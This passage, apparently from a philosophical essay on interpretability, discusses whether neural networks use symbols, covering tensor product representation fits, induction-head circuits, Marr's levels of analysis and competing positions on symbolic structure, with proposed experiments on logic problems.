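These categories don't fit representations perfectly, because Bechtel and Richardson wanted to divide a mechanism into operations, whereas "cats as subject" is something that operations act on. The operations of a list-reversing network might include binding each new letter to its position and reading out the last letter first, but a TPR fit identifies neither. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's aim as explaining how a network generalizes by dividing it into parts and studying them in isolation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* proposes dividing up the weights,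 which serves this aim more directly than a TPR fit does.

Researchers have also found operations in attention heads. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes induction heads, which specialize in copying earlier material. In one circuit, induction heads work with heads that detect repeated names and heads that suppress those names. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the circuit leads the model to predict "Mary". The components of such circuits are often highly modular, but this circuit fails after small changes in syntax. A network could therefore have a nearly decomposable representation and still process it in an integrated way.

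### Present positions on symbols in networks

Griffiths and colleagues relate symbols to neural networks using the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis. They place symbols at the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, and neural networks at the algorithmic level, which concerns the representations and processes that approximate this solution. For 7 + −6 × 3, the rules of arithmetic explain why −11 is the right answer, and the network's vectors and weights explain how it gets there. On this view, we should expect an imperfect match, because the network only approximates the ideal solution.

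Their argument starts from behaviour that cognitive scientists once treated as evidence that the mind uses symbols. Networks can now combine ideas, produce novel sentences and learn quickly from a few examples. For instance, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Such behaviour therefore no longer shows that human thought is symbolic at the algorithmic level. But symbols remain important for describing the problem, partly because these networks learned from the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and code.

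TPR fits concern internal representations, which belong to the algorithmic level. If a network behaves symbolically because it uses constituents, symbols have a place at that level too. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this possibility and call for a better understanding of how networks might implement symbolic systems. Thomas McCoy, one of Griffiths's co-authors, and colleagues conclude in a later paper that symbols matter in a network's internal processing as well as in its training.

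Eliminativists can accept that symbolic descriptions are sometimes useful. McCoy and colleagues quote McClelland and others (2010), who call symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". The successful edits are a problem for this position because a loose summary of a network's behaviour would not predict their effects so precisely.

Implementationalists face the opposite problem of explaining the remainder. They could treat it as a property of the hardware, like small voltage fluctuations in a digital circuit. This is plausible for the list networks, where the fitted vectors almost always produce the right output. McCoy and colleagues reply that even an exact neural implementation might differ from an ordinary symbolic program, since it could tolerate some kinds of noise better and learn from data by gradual adjustment. An implementationalist can accept both points and count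 them as advantages of the hardware. The disagreement then depends on whether the remainder affects which thoughts or sentences the system can handle.

*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) proposes that symbols are mainly tools for communication between agents, and that within an agent they help to formulate, describe and justify the subsymbolic activity that does the actual thinking. A fitted TPR could be a description of this kind, but the edits show that its terms also identify differences that affect the network's later computation.

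Limitivists accept the constituents and expect the deviations to be real. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the deviations may help a network combine systematic rules with statistical knowledge, and do not assume that they are defects. Some linguists think this combination is central to language. Bybee and McClelland argued in 2005 that much linguistic structure is neither discrete nor freely combinable, so purely symbolic theories miss it. On this view, the deviations could explain much of what language models do well.

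The experiments so far hardly test that possibility. As McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, a simple symbolic program could perform every task they studied perfectly, whereas networks outperform all known symbolic algorithms on most natural-language tasks. Researchers who want to know whether the remainder contributes to a network's performance should therefore study idioms, ambiguous words and ordinary conversation.

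Logic problems with familiar content would be a simpler place to start. Griffiths and colleagues note that knowledge of the world interferes with judgments of logical validity in both people and language models. "All dogs are animals; some animals are pets; therefore some dogs are pets" has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises. If replacing a model's vectors with fitted TPRs made it less likely to accept such arguments, the remainder probably carried some of the interfering knowledge. If nothing changed, the knowledge might be in the contributions of individual words, or the model might combine the words again when it produces its answer.
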